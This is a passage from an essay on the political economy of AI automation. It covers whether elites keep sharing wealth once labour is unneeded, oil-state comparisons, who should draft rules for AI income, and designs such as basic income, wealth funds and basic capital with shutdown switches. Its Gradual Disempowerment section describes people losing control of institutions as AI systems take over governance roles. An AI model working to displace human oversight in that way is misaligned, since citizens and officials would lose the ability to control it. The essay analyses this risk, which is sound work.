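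So the drop to 5 depends more on whether machines replace the security forces than on whether they replace civilian workers. A country could automate nearly all its civilian work and still face a dangerous population if its soldiers were human and had unemployed parents. Job loss does, however, take away people's power to strike, which the model leaves out. A designer would therefore need to track automation in the economy and the security forces separately, because they may not change at the same speed.

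The model is less informative about countries that are already democracies, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take the vote back once it has granted it. They argue that excluding people is costly after parties have formed, and they deal with coups in separate work. But their own historical account includes an exception in France, which introduced universal male suffrage in 1849, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup in 1851.

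If the vote is permanent, automation does no harm in this model, because the poor majority still sets the tax and there is more to tax. If the vote lasts only while people could punish anyone who took it away, the fall in *R* that makes new democracies unlikely also endangers existing ones. We can't tell from the numbers which of these is true.

### Rulers without a reason, and systems without a ruler

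In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the argument from need to both states and companies. They argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those organizations' hold on power. Schools, courts and roads pay for themselves by making citizens more productive. Once AI does the work, spending on data centres brings a return but spending on schools no longer does. Drago and Laine call the resulting loss of interest in people the intelligence curse.

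They add that a state taxing AI heavily to fund a basic income could fall behind another state that reinvests the money, so even a well-meaning government might hesitate. As an older example of technology determining whom rulers need, they cite work by McInnes and colleagues on metals. Bronze was scarce and equipped only a small chariot-riding elite, which dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large bodies of infantry, and both power and wealth then became less concentrated. The example supports the premise about soldiers better than the one about workers.

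*The Intelligence Curse* also makes an argument about capital that would hold even if the transfers never stopped. A founder with few resources can beat a rich incumbent today because talent is hard to buy. Investors struggle to recognise it, there is little of it, and gifted people often care about something other than pay. AI workers can be copied at will and have no such preferences, so anyone with enough capital could buy top-level work in any field. People who start without capital would lose the main way outsiders have risen.

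The danger here is a society in which everyone lives comfortably and nobody's position changes. Drago and Laine doubt that politics would reduce the inequality. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, for the claim that large reductions have come only with total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics. They allow that a new political movement might break the pattern, perhaps because people without jobs would have time for politics. This outcome could happen even if a basic income were paid on time for fifty years, so a designer who worries about it has to consider who can acquire assets as well as who gets paid.

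*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over institutions even without a selfish ruler. It argues that two kinds of influence keep economies, cultures and states serving people. The explicit kind is exercised through votes, boycotts and consumer choice. The implicit kind comes from institutions' need for human work and judgement, which keeps them from straying too far from what people will tolerate. We have never seen the implicit kind disappear, so it is easy to underestimate.

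The paper argues that people also influence the state implicitly, through taxes, security and law. A government funded by AI profits has less reason to cultivate a productive population. Human police and soldiers restrain a government because they can refuse orders and because it cannot badly mistreat the families they come from. Machines have no families, so replacing police and soldiers with them would remove the second restraint. Officials and judges apply the law with some discretion, and citizens can usually follow the reasoning. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most legislation, people might need another AI system to find out what their rights were.

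This could happen without anyone planning it. A ministry might automate its benefits office because software is faster and makes fewer mistakes, and a rival country might automate its army. Each system may do what its operator asked. Crime and petty corruption might fall, and elections might still take place, while fewer and fewer decisions depended on the result. In the worst case, even the people nominally in charge lose control, so owning shares or holding office gives little protection.

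Drago and Laine fear that redistribution will not happen, while Kulveit and colleagues see a risk in redistribution itself. If the state replaces lost wages, households depend more on the state just as it depends less on their taxes, so redistribution moves the problem from the economy into politics. This is a reason to be careful about who makes the payments and on what conditions, but a weak reason for making none, since people without income would have even less influence.

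Both accounts assume that AI keeps improving until it can take over nearly every role that gives people leverage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalled while states still needed many human technicians, officers or judges, those groups would keep some bargaining power, which they might use for everyone's benefit or only their own. Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose control without a coup, but they reason mostly from incentives and historical parallels, which give little basis for estimating how likely this loss is or how long it would take.

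### What oil states can show

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of whether rulers share because they need their people. A government that sells oil can fund itself without taxing its people much, so if the idea is right, oil states should be less democratic and less generous than others. Political scientists call a country that lives on such income a rentier state, and the harm that often comes with it the resource curse.

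Michael Ross made the best-known case for a political curse in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, he found that states more dependent on oil exports scored lower on a scale of democracy, inside and outside the Middle East, after allowing for differences such as income. Dependence on other mineral exports had a similar effect. He found some support for three mechanisms. Governments with oil money can tax lightly and buy support, they can pay for stronger security forces, and their people are slower to move into the kinds of education and work that help citizens organize.

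Comparing countries may not show whether oil caused an autocracy to last. Suppose a poor autocracy strikes oil in 1930 and is still an autocracy in 1990, while a neighbour without oil has become a democracy. The oil may have kept the autocracy in place, or the country may have had weak courts and no parties before the discovery and would have stayed an autocracy anyway. Statistical controls can adjust only for measured differences.

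Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They used data on 168 countries, going back as far as 1800, to follow many of them from before they produced oil or minerals. They asked whether a country became less democratic as it grew more dependent on resources, and compared it with similar countries that had none. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to promote dictatorship in the long run. If anything, resources were associated with slightly more democracy.

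Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect on democracy changed in the 1970s, which the long series obscures. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the oil profit in many producing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the profit themselves. Andersen and Ross find that oil did hold back democracy after that. If they are right, income frees a government from depending on its citizens only when the government controls it. In countries where AI profits went mainly to private or foreign companies, the danger would instead be that those companies were strong enough to do without the government.

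Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the figure was still 109 in 2010, down from 263. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference much as Acemoglu and Robinson do, arguing that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

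That is more encouraging for people in oil states than for people after automation, because it makes generosity depend on the threat. Drago and Laine raise three objections to relying on that threat. The incentive to neglect people remains, a regime that has bought peace can return to repression, and a government with advanced AI could detect most threats before they became serious. Of the three, detection most distinguishes AI from oil, although nobody has tested it against a determined population.

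They also expect the curse to be stronger with AI. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to train people for other work, and oil states still need human soldiers, clerks and engineers. But the countries likely to automate first include some long-established democracies. Drago and Laine report a 2019 finding by Masi and Ricciuti that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. Norway had a capable civil service and working courts before its oil. Good institutions can evidently survive a windfall that makes taxpayers less important, but no oil state has tested whether they can survive without human officials and soldiers.

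Drago and Laine offer a warning sign that a statistics office could track, the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If the share from AI companies rose towards those oil levels, the government would be becoming a rentier state. The rise would appear in published accounts well before any cut in benefits, though Norway's example shows that a high share need not end badly.

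### Pensioners as a counterexample

Trammell and Ho think this argument may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour the market does not value much, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. If governments supported people only because they needed their labour and the taxes on it, those payments should have stopped long ago.

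Trammell and Ho also explain how such payments could last. Rich people's taxes fund the courts and inspectors that pursue any one of them who cheats, so in effect they enforce the tax on one another. Each pays partly to avoid being pursued. This arrangement does not depend on whether the recipients can work or riot. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop it from lasting indefinitely, but they concede that a shock, or a new bargain among the wealthy, could upset it. The same enforcement would also work if the wealthy agreed to spend the money on themselves, so it does not guarantee that anyone else receives it.

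In the main model of Acemoglu and Robinson's paper, people respond only to the current situation and cannot punish a promise broken earlier. If they can, fear of later punishment makes promises more credible, and transfers can prevent revolt without giving people the vote, even when threats of revolt are somewhat rarer. If threats are rare enough, the promises still fail. The recipients do the punishing in that model, whereas Trammell and Ho rely on other taxpayers, so their version could work even if the population had no power, provided there were enough taxpayers of comparable size. If a million owners share the tax bill, the rest can easily pursue one who cheats. But if the first builder pays 60 per cent of all tax, the others have to fund enforcement against a company larger than all of them combined, and the government may be afraid to start.

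Pensions also have sources of support that a universal income might lack. Today's workers pay for them partly because they expect to grow old, and because they would otherwise have to support their own parents. Many people think pensioners have earned their pensions. Pensioners also vote, and most other voters in their countries work. Disability benefits work partly as insurance, since anyone might need them. An owner of robot factories who pays for strangers' basic income would not expect to need it one day.

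Foreign aid comes closer to showing what goodwill achieves without those supports. Its recipients have no vote in the donor country, and the donor's economy mostly does not need their labour. Rich countries together give well under 1 per cent of their national income. Transfers to fellow citizens might be more generous, because people usually feel more obligation towards them than towards foreigners. Even a small percentage could keep people comfortable if output had grown enough, so goodwill might prevent poverty after automation but still leave most people with a tiny share of output.

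The strongest support for transfers after automation is the number of voters who would receive them, an advantage pensioners have only in part. If nearly everyone lives on transfers, no party could win a fair election by promising to abolish them. On this view, a universal payment is politically safer than a benefit for the disabled, who are a minority almost everywhere. But this protection lasts only as long as elections decide who commands the tax office, the police and the army. We cannot tell from today's pensions whether elections would still decide this when no voter's labour is needed, because every government that pays those pensions still needs millions of its voters to work.

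## Who should write the rules

Transfers are more likely to last if the rules are settled while governments and companies still need people, so it matters who writes the rules and how soon. AI companies could write them, as could a national executive, a legislature, an expert commission, a citizens' assembly or an international body. Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery, much like jurors, while delegates to most constitutional conventions are elected.

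The body that drafts the rules needs legitimacy, meaning that people who dislike the result still accept the body's right to decide. It needs to understand AI and public finance, and to finish before the first builder is strong enough to ignore it. It should not stand to gain from what it writes. The rules will also affect people outside the builder's country, so it matters whether they have any say. The table gives rough judgements for a democracy that is home to a leading AI company.

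| Drafter | Legitimacy | Competence | Speed | Independence from those who gain | Say for people abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Low | High on AI, lower on public finance | Weeks | None | Only as customers |
| National executive | Moderate | Good if it keeps expert staff | Weeks to months | Low if it wants the technology itself | Through diplomacy |
| Legislature | High | Depends on staff | Often years | Exposed to campaign money | Almost none |
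| Expert commission | Depends on who appoints it | High | Months | Depends on members' past and future jobs | Possible through membership |
| Citizens' assembly or convention | High if voters trust the selection | Low at first, but members can learn | About a year | Good | Only by invitation |
| International body | Depends on governments' consent | Mixed | Years or decades | Weak if the builder's state has a veto | Best of the six |

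AI companies and the executive branch can act fastest, but they are also the most likely to build advanced AI first. An expert commission could be a compromise, but independent members would be hard to find because most people who understand frontier AI have worked for the companies, owned their shares or taken their research grants.

### Choosing before anyone knows who will win

People find it easier to agree on fair rules when they cannot tell who would profit from unfair ones. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed this argument in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A voter knows whether she will pay a particular tax, but when she is choosing how her country will set taxes for the next fifty years, she cannot know how often she will be on the losing side. Self-interest alone then pushes her towards a procedure she could accept even when she loses. Economists call this uncertainty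 about one's own future position the veil of uncertainty.

Suppose five companies are racing to build transformative AI, and the winner will gain 100. A proposed rule would take half the prize and divide it equally among all five, so the winner would get 60 and each of the others 10. As long as each company has a one-in-five chance of winning, its average gain is 20 with or without the rule. But under the rule it would get either 60 or 10, instead of 100 or nothing, so any company that dislikes risk should sign.

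Now let one company pull ahead until its chance is 60 per cent and the other four have 10 per cent each. The rule lowers the leader's average gain from 60 to 40 and raises each of the others' from 10 to 15. If *n* companies compete for a prize *W*, the rule redistributes a share *s*, and a company's chance of winning is *p*, its average gain changes by

s × W × (1/n − p)

Any company with a better than average chance of winning expects to lose from the rule. Once the race is over, the winner's *p* is 1 and it loses 40 under the rule. If the other four companies signed without the leader, the agreement would achieve little, because the leader will probably hold the prize.

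In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where they did not know their own class, talents or idea of a good life. He argued that they would secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and then allow only those inequalities that most benefit the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise average well-being instead, which could leave a minority poor if everyone else gained enough.

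Rawls's veil of ignorance is a thought experiment, so it still applies when one builder pulls ahead in the race. We can use it to judge a rule unfair after the race as well as before, but it gives the winner no selfish reason to care. Buchanan and Tullock argue that people who don't know how a rule will affect them have a selfish reason to choose a fair one, but that reason disappears as the winner becomes known.

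The AI companies are still fairly uncertain which of them will win, given that the median lead on Epoch AI's index lasted about seven weeks. Most other people already know that they will not. A farmer in Peru knows that she will not own the first builder, and her government knows that it will not host it. Uncertainty about the winner might persuade one AI company to bargain with another, but it gives neither company a reason to bargain with the farmer. More people in rich countries are uncertain how they will fare, since many lawyers and programmers cannot yet tell whether they will lose their jobs to automation or grow richer from it through their pensions.

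Waiting also has an advantage, because people learn which problems the rules need to address. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until they are hard to control. He uses it to explain why Anthropic asked only for transparency laws in 2025 and now wants binding ones.

Drafters could handle the dilemma by separating decisions about fairness from decisions that depend on facts not yet known. They could settle early what share of machine income goes to the public and who may change that share, because a future winner will want to reopen those terms. They could leave the exact tax base until they know which assets have become scarce.

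### Drafters and their own institutions

The political theorist Jon Elster, who compared constitution-making across two centuries, observed that drafters tend to favour the bodies they belong to. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), he argued that a legislature writing a constitution is likely to give the legislature too much power, and that an executive that helps draft one will strengthen the executive. He recommended that a specially convened assembly write the constitution and that legislatures have no central part in ratifying it.

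The pattern is plausible, but Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount cautioned in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* (2009) that there was far more speculation than evidence about such effects. The pattern also doesn't require bad faith. A finance ministry might run every citizen's payment through its own accounts because it trusts them.

One remedy is to bar drafters from the posts they create. France's Constituent Assembly did this in 1791 by making its members ineligible for the next legislature. As a result, no one in the new legislature had written the constitution it had to work with. For an economic scheme, a milder rule might bar drafters from sitting on the fund's board or working for AI companies for ten years.

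### Three trials of public drafting

In 2004, the Canadian province of British Columbia held a citizens' assembly on whether to change how it elected its legislature. Officials drew by lot a man and a woman from each of 79 electoral districts and two Indigenous members, 160 people in all. The members spent most of the year studying voting systems, attending 50 public hearings and debating, then voted 146 to 7 to recommend a form of proportional representation.

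The legislature had required the change to win 60 per cent of the vote in a referendum and majorities in 60 per cent of the districts. In May 2005 the proposal won majorities in 77 of the 79 districts but only 57.7 per cent of the vote, so the old system stayed. The politicians who set the thresholds owed their seats to the old system, which fits Elster's suspicion, although many places require more than a bare majority to change basic rules.

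Support for the proposal also fell to 39 per cent when the province voted on the same system again in 2009. In *Deliberation, Information, and Trust* (2008), Cutler, Johnston and colleagues found that both trust in the assembly and knowledge of the voting system had drawn people to the proposal in 2005. That trust may have faded by 2009.

Iceland tried to rewrite its whole constitution after its banks collapsed in 2008. In 2010 voters elected 25 people from 522 candidates to draft the new text. Sitting members of parliament could not stand. Little more than a third of the electorate voted, and the supreme court annulled the election over procedural faults, so parliament appointed nearly all the winners to a council. The council published its drafts online as it worked, invited comments, and unanimously approved a complete text in July 2011, after about four months.

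In an advisory referendum in October 2012, two thirds of voters wanted the draft as the basis for a new constitution. On a separate question, 83 per cent wanted natural resources not privately owned to become national property. Parliament never held a final vote on the bill. Opponents of the draft came to power in the election of April 2013, and it lapsed.

Iceland's case is the closest of the three to designing an economic system, because the resources clause concerned who owns a source of rent. The clause threatened the companies that hold the country's fishing quotas, and Thorvaldur Gylfason, an economist who sat on the council, blamed their influence over politicians for the draft's failure. The draft also had faults. The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, warned in 2013 that parts were vague and that its complicated division of powers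 risked deadlock. Parliament could have fixed those faults, but it let the draft lapse.

Chile's first attempt went wrong at an earlier stage. After mass protests in 2019, 78 per cent of voters asked for a new constitution, and in May 2021 they elected a convention of 155 people, with 17 seats for Indigenous peoples. Each article needed a two-thirds majority, and the political right won fewer than a third of the seats, so the other delegates could pass articles without it. The convention's draft had 388 articles, and 62 per cent of voters rejected it in September 2022. Voting was compulsory in that referendum, and turnout was about 86 per cent, roughly twice that of the convention election, so many of the people who judged the draft had not helped choose its writers.

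For a second attempt, Congress named 24 experts, who agreed on a text across party lines, but this time the right dominated the elected council that then revised it. In December 2023, 56 per cent of voters rejected that draft as well.

In British Columbia and Iceland, most referendum voters supported the drafts, but the ratification process blocked them. In Chile, ratification worked as it should, because voters rejected drafts that had too little support outside the bodies that wrote them. A better ratification procedure would let people with no stake in the old rules set the approval threshold, and would give the legislature a deadline to vote. These changes would not have helped Chile, which needed drafters who represented the voters they would later have to persuade, and a rule that required the majority to win over some of its opponents.

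None of these bodies had to design a tax on computing or a national investment fund, but British Columbia's members mastered one technical subject within months. An assembly could plausibly decide how much of the income from machines citizens should receive and who may change the amount, and have specialists turn those decisions into law. Drafting took between four months and a year in all three places, so the objection that assemblies are too slow is weaker than it first seems.

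### What the AI companies have proposed

AI companies have published some of the most prominent drafts so far. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper of about a dozen pages from the company's global affairs team, appeared on 6 April 2026. It aims to share prosperity broadly, reduce AI's risks, and widen access to the technology. Its central economic idea is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay the returns directly to them. As Gardels points out in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the paper leaves open how to finance the fund.

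The Decoder also found proposals to raise capital gains taxes on top earners and to trial a four-day week without loss of pay, along with a claim that access to AI is as basic to economic life as literacy or electricity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) lists faster construction of the electricity grid and safety-net programmes that respond quickly to disruption. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Urges New Economic Rules for the AI Era*, companies would also report worrying incidents to a public authority, and governments would adapt the tax base to changes in the economy.

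OpenAI described all this as a starting point for others to refine or challenge. It invited comments by email, received more than 400, and had stopped taking them by 9 June. It also offered research grants of up to $100,000, with up to $1 million in credits for its models, and opened a workshop in Washington for discussions.

Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, that no party has more at stake in this conversation than OpenAI. She thinks OpenAI's paper deserves to be taken seriously as agenda-setting, provided the conversation does not end with OpenAI. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment was harsher, saying that such large reforms would never emerge without hard political work and that publishing them without it provided an excuse for having no regulation at all. Soribel Feliz, who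 advised the US Senate on AI in 2023 and 2024, recalled hearing most of the ideas there and saw no mechanism in the paper for carrying them out.

OpenAI's conduct gives these doubts some support. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) compares OpenAI's paper with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required outside audits and incident reports and created a public computing cluster. OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto the bill, which he did, yet its paper now recommends similar measures. Salvaggio allows that the company may have objected to a single state making such rules, or to the bill's details. He also argues that the Public Wealth Fund would tie social programmes to the AI industry's success. If he is right, citizens who depend on the fund might oppose regulation that lowers its returns.

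Defenders reply that the companies know the technology best, that governments have produced little, and that anyone is free to object. Gardels, who expects companies to serve their own interests, still finds the paper more comprehensive than anything from public policymakers. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who often criticizes OpenAI, called the paper a real improvement on the company's earlier documents.

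AI companies know more than outsiders about what their models can do and how fast they are improving. Their claim to superior knowledge is much weaker for tax law, and it gives them no authority to decide what citizens deserve. Outsiders are free to object to a company's proposals, but that freedom counts for less than it seems because they start from the company's list of options and usually have less money and staff. OpenAI chooses which researchers receive its grants, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* promises funding for approaches that give citizens a voice in economic institutions. Such research may be excellent, but the public would have more reason to trust it if someone else awarded the money.

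Both leading companies also recommend arrangements that resemble their own, much as Elster would expect. OpenAI's paper proposes that policymakers and AI companies decide together how to finance the wealth fund, and it urges other developers to adopt public-benefit structures like OpenAI's. Amodei cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one example of the accountability the industry needs, although he asks for mechanisms that go further.

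Amodei's essay is more specific about safety than about distribution. He proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block the release of any model that failed. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he suggests long-term income support, perhaps a universal basic income funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains. He mentions universal capital accounts as an alternative. He does not specify amounts or name a body to set them.

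Companies that help write safety rules may also gain from the cost of complying with them. Digital Watch's *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance* warns that technical requirements can shut out smaller competitors. A threshold based on computing power partly avoids this by exempting small developers, but a challenger that grows past it would still face costs that Anthropic and OpenAI can easily afford. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and that each needs checks on its power. His argument is a good reason not to let either write the rules alone.

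### The White House accord and the new Congress

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of rules they agreed on without Congress. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for all of this. Trump described the accord as almost like a constitution, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign.

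The accord covers safety controls rather than ownership, taxes or payments. Unlike most constitutions, it neither binds its signatories nor settles who may change it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. That would save legislators time, but it would also let the regulated companies write the first draft, as in the form of capture that Stigler described.

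On the same day, Trump ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. If Congress later uses that definition to tax or regulate AI, the officials who wrote it will have influenced which companies the law covers.

Five weeks later, Democrats took the House and the Senate in the midterm elections, giving Trump an opposition Congress for his last two years in office (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the result to voters' opposition to data centres.

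Money from the AI industry went to both sides of the argument over regulation in the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which favours stricter rules and is partly funded by Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats, so the win rates are a poor measure of influence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, gave Leading the Future $25 million and cancelled a second $25 million gift after employees protested. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* reports that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million in total, most of it for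 Republican campaigns.

Money did not decide every race. In a New York primary, Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, and he lost to a candidate whose side had $8 million from Leading the Future. But a legislator who wants to regulate or tax AI companies now has to consider which of them will pay for the next campaign. The pro-regulation money also comes from a company that could be the first to build advanced AI.

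From January 2027, the new Democratic majority in Congress plans to protect consumers from electricity costs caused by data centres, require independent testing of advanced models, and clarify when companies are liable for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). McQue's *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026) also mentions rules on personal data and the ban on superintelligent AI that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. These plans mostly concern safety and consumer protection, and leave open who will own the machines and who will receive the income.

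Passing any of them will be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Claims Journal reports that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at Raymond James, thinks legislation is much likelier than people expect, particularly after a crisis. The new committee chairs will be able to make executives testify under oath without anyone else's agreement. This power may be the most useful result of the election for a future drafter, since it lets a public body learn what the companies know without relying on their goodwill.

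### People outside the builder's country

About 96 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States and had no vote in those elections. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) describes what AI could do to the poorest of them. It calls a person economically invisible if the systems that allocate credit, insurance and contracts cannot reliably observe or check that person's identity, transactions or work. For example, a market trader who deals in cash might fail an automated credit check. Without the loan, she does less business and creates fewer records, so she looks worse at the next check.

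Lechuga López and Lara think the most likely future for poorer countries is an intensified version of the present, in which the well connected gain and everyone else slowly drops out. On their account, a worker loses her place in the economy before any machine can do her job. In the worst case, rich countries no longer need poor countries' labour or markets, and exclude them instead of exploiting them. They offer this as a hypothesis, supported by early signs rather than measurements. It also complicates the design of an international body, because the people who would represent poor countries are often the privileged ones, whom they expect to stay connected to the AI economy.

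The companies' drafts offer people abroad some benefits but little power. In its paper, OpenAI proposes giving "every citizen" a share of the wealth fund, but mentions people everywhere only when discussing the use of AI. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips, coordinate safety rules and help bring AI's benefits to developing countries, for instance through faster approval of new drugs. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, so latecomers, including many of the poorest countries, would accept terms the founders had already written.

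There is a serious case for leaving the decision to the builder's country. Its voters can remove their own government but not an international body, and a body in which every state has a veto may never decide anything. The opposing case is that the rules will affect people everywhere, and that more than one country is owed something because the AI was trained on the world's writing. A national assembly could partly satisfy both sides by hearing foreign members and proposing a fixed share of machine income for people abroad. It would need to do so early, while the United States and China each still have some reason to insure against losing the race, though neither has a selfish reason to include countries outside it.

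The law of the sea shows how such a bargain can fail. In 1982, before anyone had mined the deep seabed commercially, a United Nations convention declared its minerals the common heritage of mankind and created an authority to license mining and share the proceeds. The United States objected to the mining rules and stayed out of the convention, even after other governments rewrote the rules in 1994 to meet its complaints. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law, without waiting for the authority.

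## Choosing what citizens hold

Whoever writes the rules has to decide what each citizen receives. A monthly payment, a claim on a state fund and a personal block of shares could all pay the same amount in the first year, but they leave people in very different positions if the payer later wants to stop. Trammell and Ho therefore rank the options by how much control over capital they give. The table applies four practical tests to each step on their scale. One is dilution, which happens when a company issues new shares to other people, so each existing share becomes a smaller part of the whole.

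| What citizens get | Who can stop the payment | If the company moves abroad | Dilution and sale | Who votes the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Each donor | The donor decides | Citizens hold nothing to dilute or sell | The owners |
| Basic income | The legislature | The state must find another taxpayer | No shares, but people may borrow against future payments | The owners |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The legislature, or company boards that withhold dividends | The fund keeps its shares | Both possible unless the law prevents them | The fund's managers |
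| Basic capital | Company boards | Citizens keep their shares | Both possible unless the law prevents them | Citizens, if the shares carry votes |
| Basic capital with a switch | Company boards, at the risk of a shutdown | The switch works while the machines stay within reach | Nobody can dilute a machine, but its owner might sell it | Citizens, who can also stop the machines |

### From charity to a switch on the machine

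Trammell and Ho imagine robot owners who need one another's cooperation and withhold it from anyone who fails to make a yearly gift to the rest of the population. This custom would need no law, but the same shocks that threaten tax enforcement among the wealthy could end it. Trammell and Ho know of no one who proposes relying on it.

A universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, is backed by tax law. Citizens influence it only by electing the government that collects the money. They can also lose the benefit by borrowing heavily against future payments, so the state might restrict such loans, as the United States already does for Social Security.

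Under universal basic services, the state would supply food, housing, health care and other necessities free of charge. Nobody could gamble away a place in a clinic or pledge it to a lender. But the state would decide what people need, and it could let quality decline without announcing a cut, for example by letting the waiting list at a free clinic grow to nine months. A cut to a cash payment would be easier to notice because it would show up on every bank statement.

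A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder. The state can then influence a company through votes as well as laws, and it keeps its claim to dividends if the company leaves the country. But that claim is safe only while the state's relations with the new host country are good enough. In 2022, for example, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

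Universal basic capital puts the shares in each citizen's own name. A government that wanted them back would have to confiscate property from millions of people, which is harder to do quietly than cutting a budget line. But a board can still withhold dividends, and people can still sell their shares. Growiec and colleagues argue that nobody should be able to transfer or accumulate these holdings, because otherwise the scheme would lose its effect on inequality. Under that rule, though, a person who needs an operation or wants to start a business could not raise money from her main asset.

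In the most extreme version, each citizen would own particular machines, fitted with switches that let the owner direct, shut down or even destroy them. Trammell and Ho offer this mainly to show where the principle leads, and they warn of immense risks if a government did it badly. Citizens could use the switches as workers use strikes now. However, anyone who hacked the switches could cut off a city's water, and a government willing to arrest strikers would also be willing to seize switches. A designer could reduce the danger from hacking by exempting waterworks and hospitals, and by requiring many owners, perhaps a tenth of those who hold a given factory, to act together.

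Some proposals would give people computing power instead of money or shares. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a "universal basic compute", in which everybody would get a slice of a future model's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or give away. Much would depend on whether people were entitled to a share of the capacity or a fixed number of computations. If total capacity grew tenfold, people with a fixed share would have ten times as much computing power, while those with a fixed number of computations would have the same amount, and each computation would be much cheaper. In either case the data centre's operator, which might be the first builder, could cut off the supply.

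Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that private companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, under safety rules set by governments. Investors from any country, including foreign governments, could own shares in these companies. Bostrom argues that this is more realistic than a new international laboratory, because company law and stock markets already exist. It could also calm a race between states, since a government that owns part of the leading company gains when that company succeeds.

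Open investment does more for people abroad than most national schemes, but only for those with savings. The Peruvian farmer would be allowed to buy shares but couldn't afford any. Investors with more money would get more votes, and the host government could still nationalise the company or exclude foreign shareholders. Bostrom's model is therefore better for reassuring rival powers than for supporting people who have lost their wages, unless someone also gives those people shares.

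### Why not just pay cash?

Trammell and Ho take seriously the objection that people with a generous basic income could buy shares for themselves, or a family farm, or nothing, and they give several possible answers. People used to living on wages might save too little. A state fund could invest in private companies that small savers cannot invest in, and could spread the cost of managing the money. Ownership may also protect people other than the owner. They compare this with the American founders' view that widespread gun ownership would protect neighbours from oppression as well as the gun owners themselves.

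The last argument is the strongest, because individuals cannot solve the problem by choosing carefully. Someone who sells her shares to a billionaire gets the full price, while everybody bears the loss of widely spread ownership. Even if each sale is sensible, a handful of people can end up owning the economy. A ban on sales prevents that, but it also stops people who have good reasons to sell.

### What the redistribution model finds

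Growiec and colleagues compare the policies in a model where production needs machines and instructions. Physical capital *K*, which includes chips and robots, carries out the work. Human minds *H* or AI software supply the instructions:

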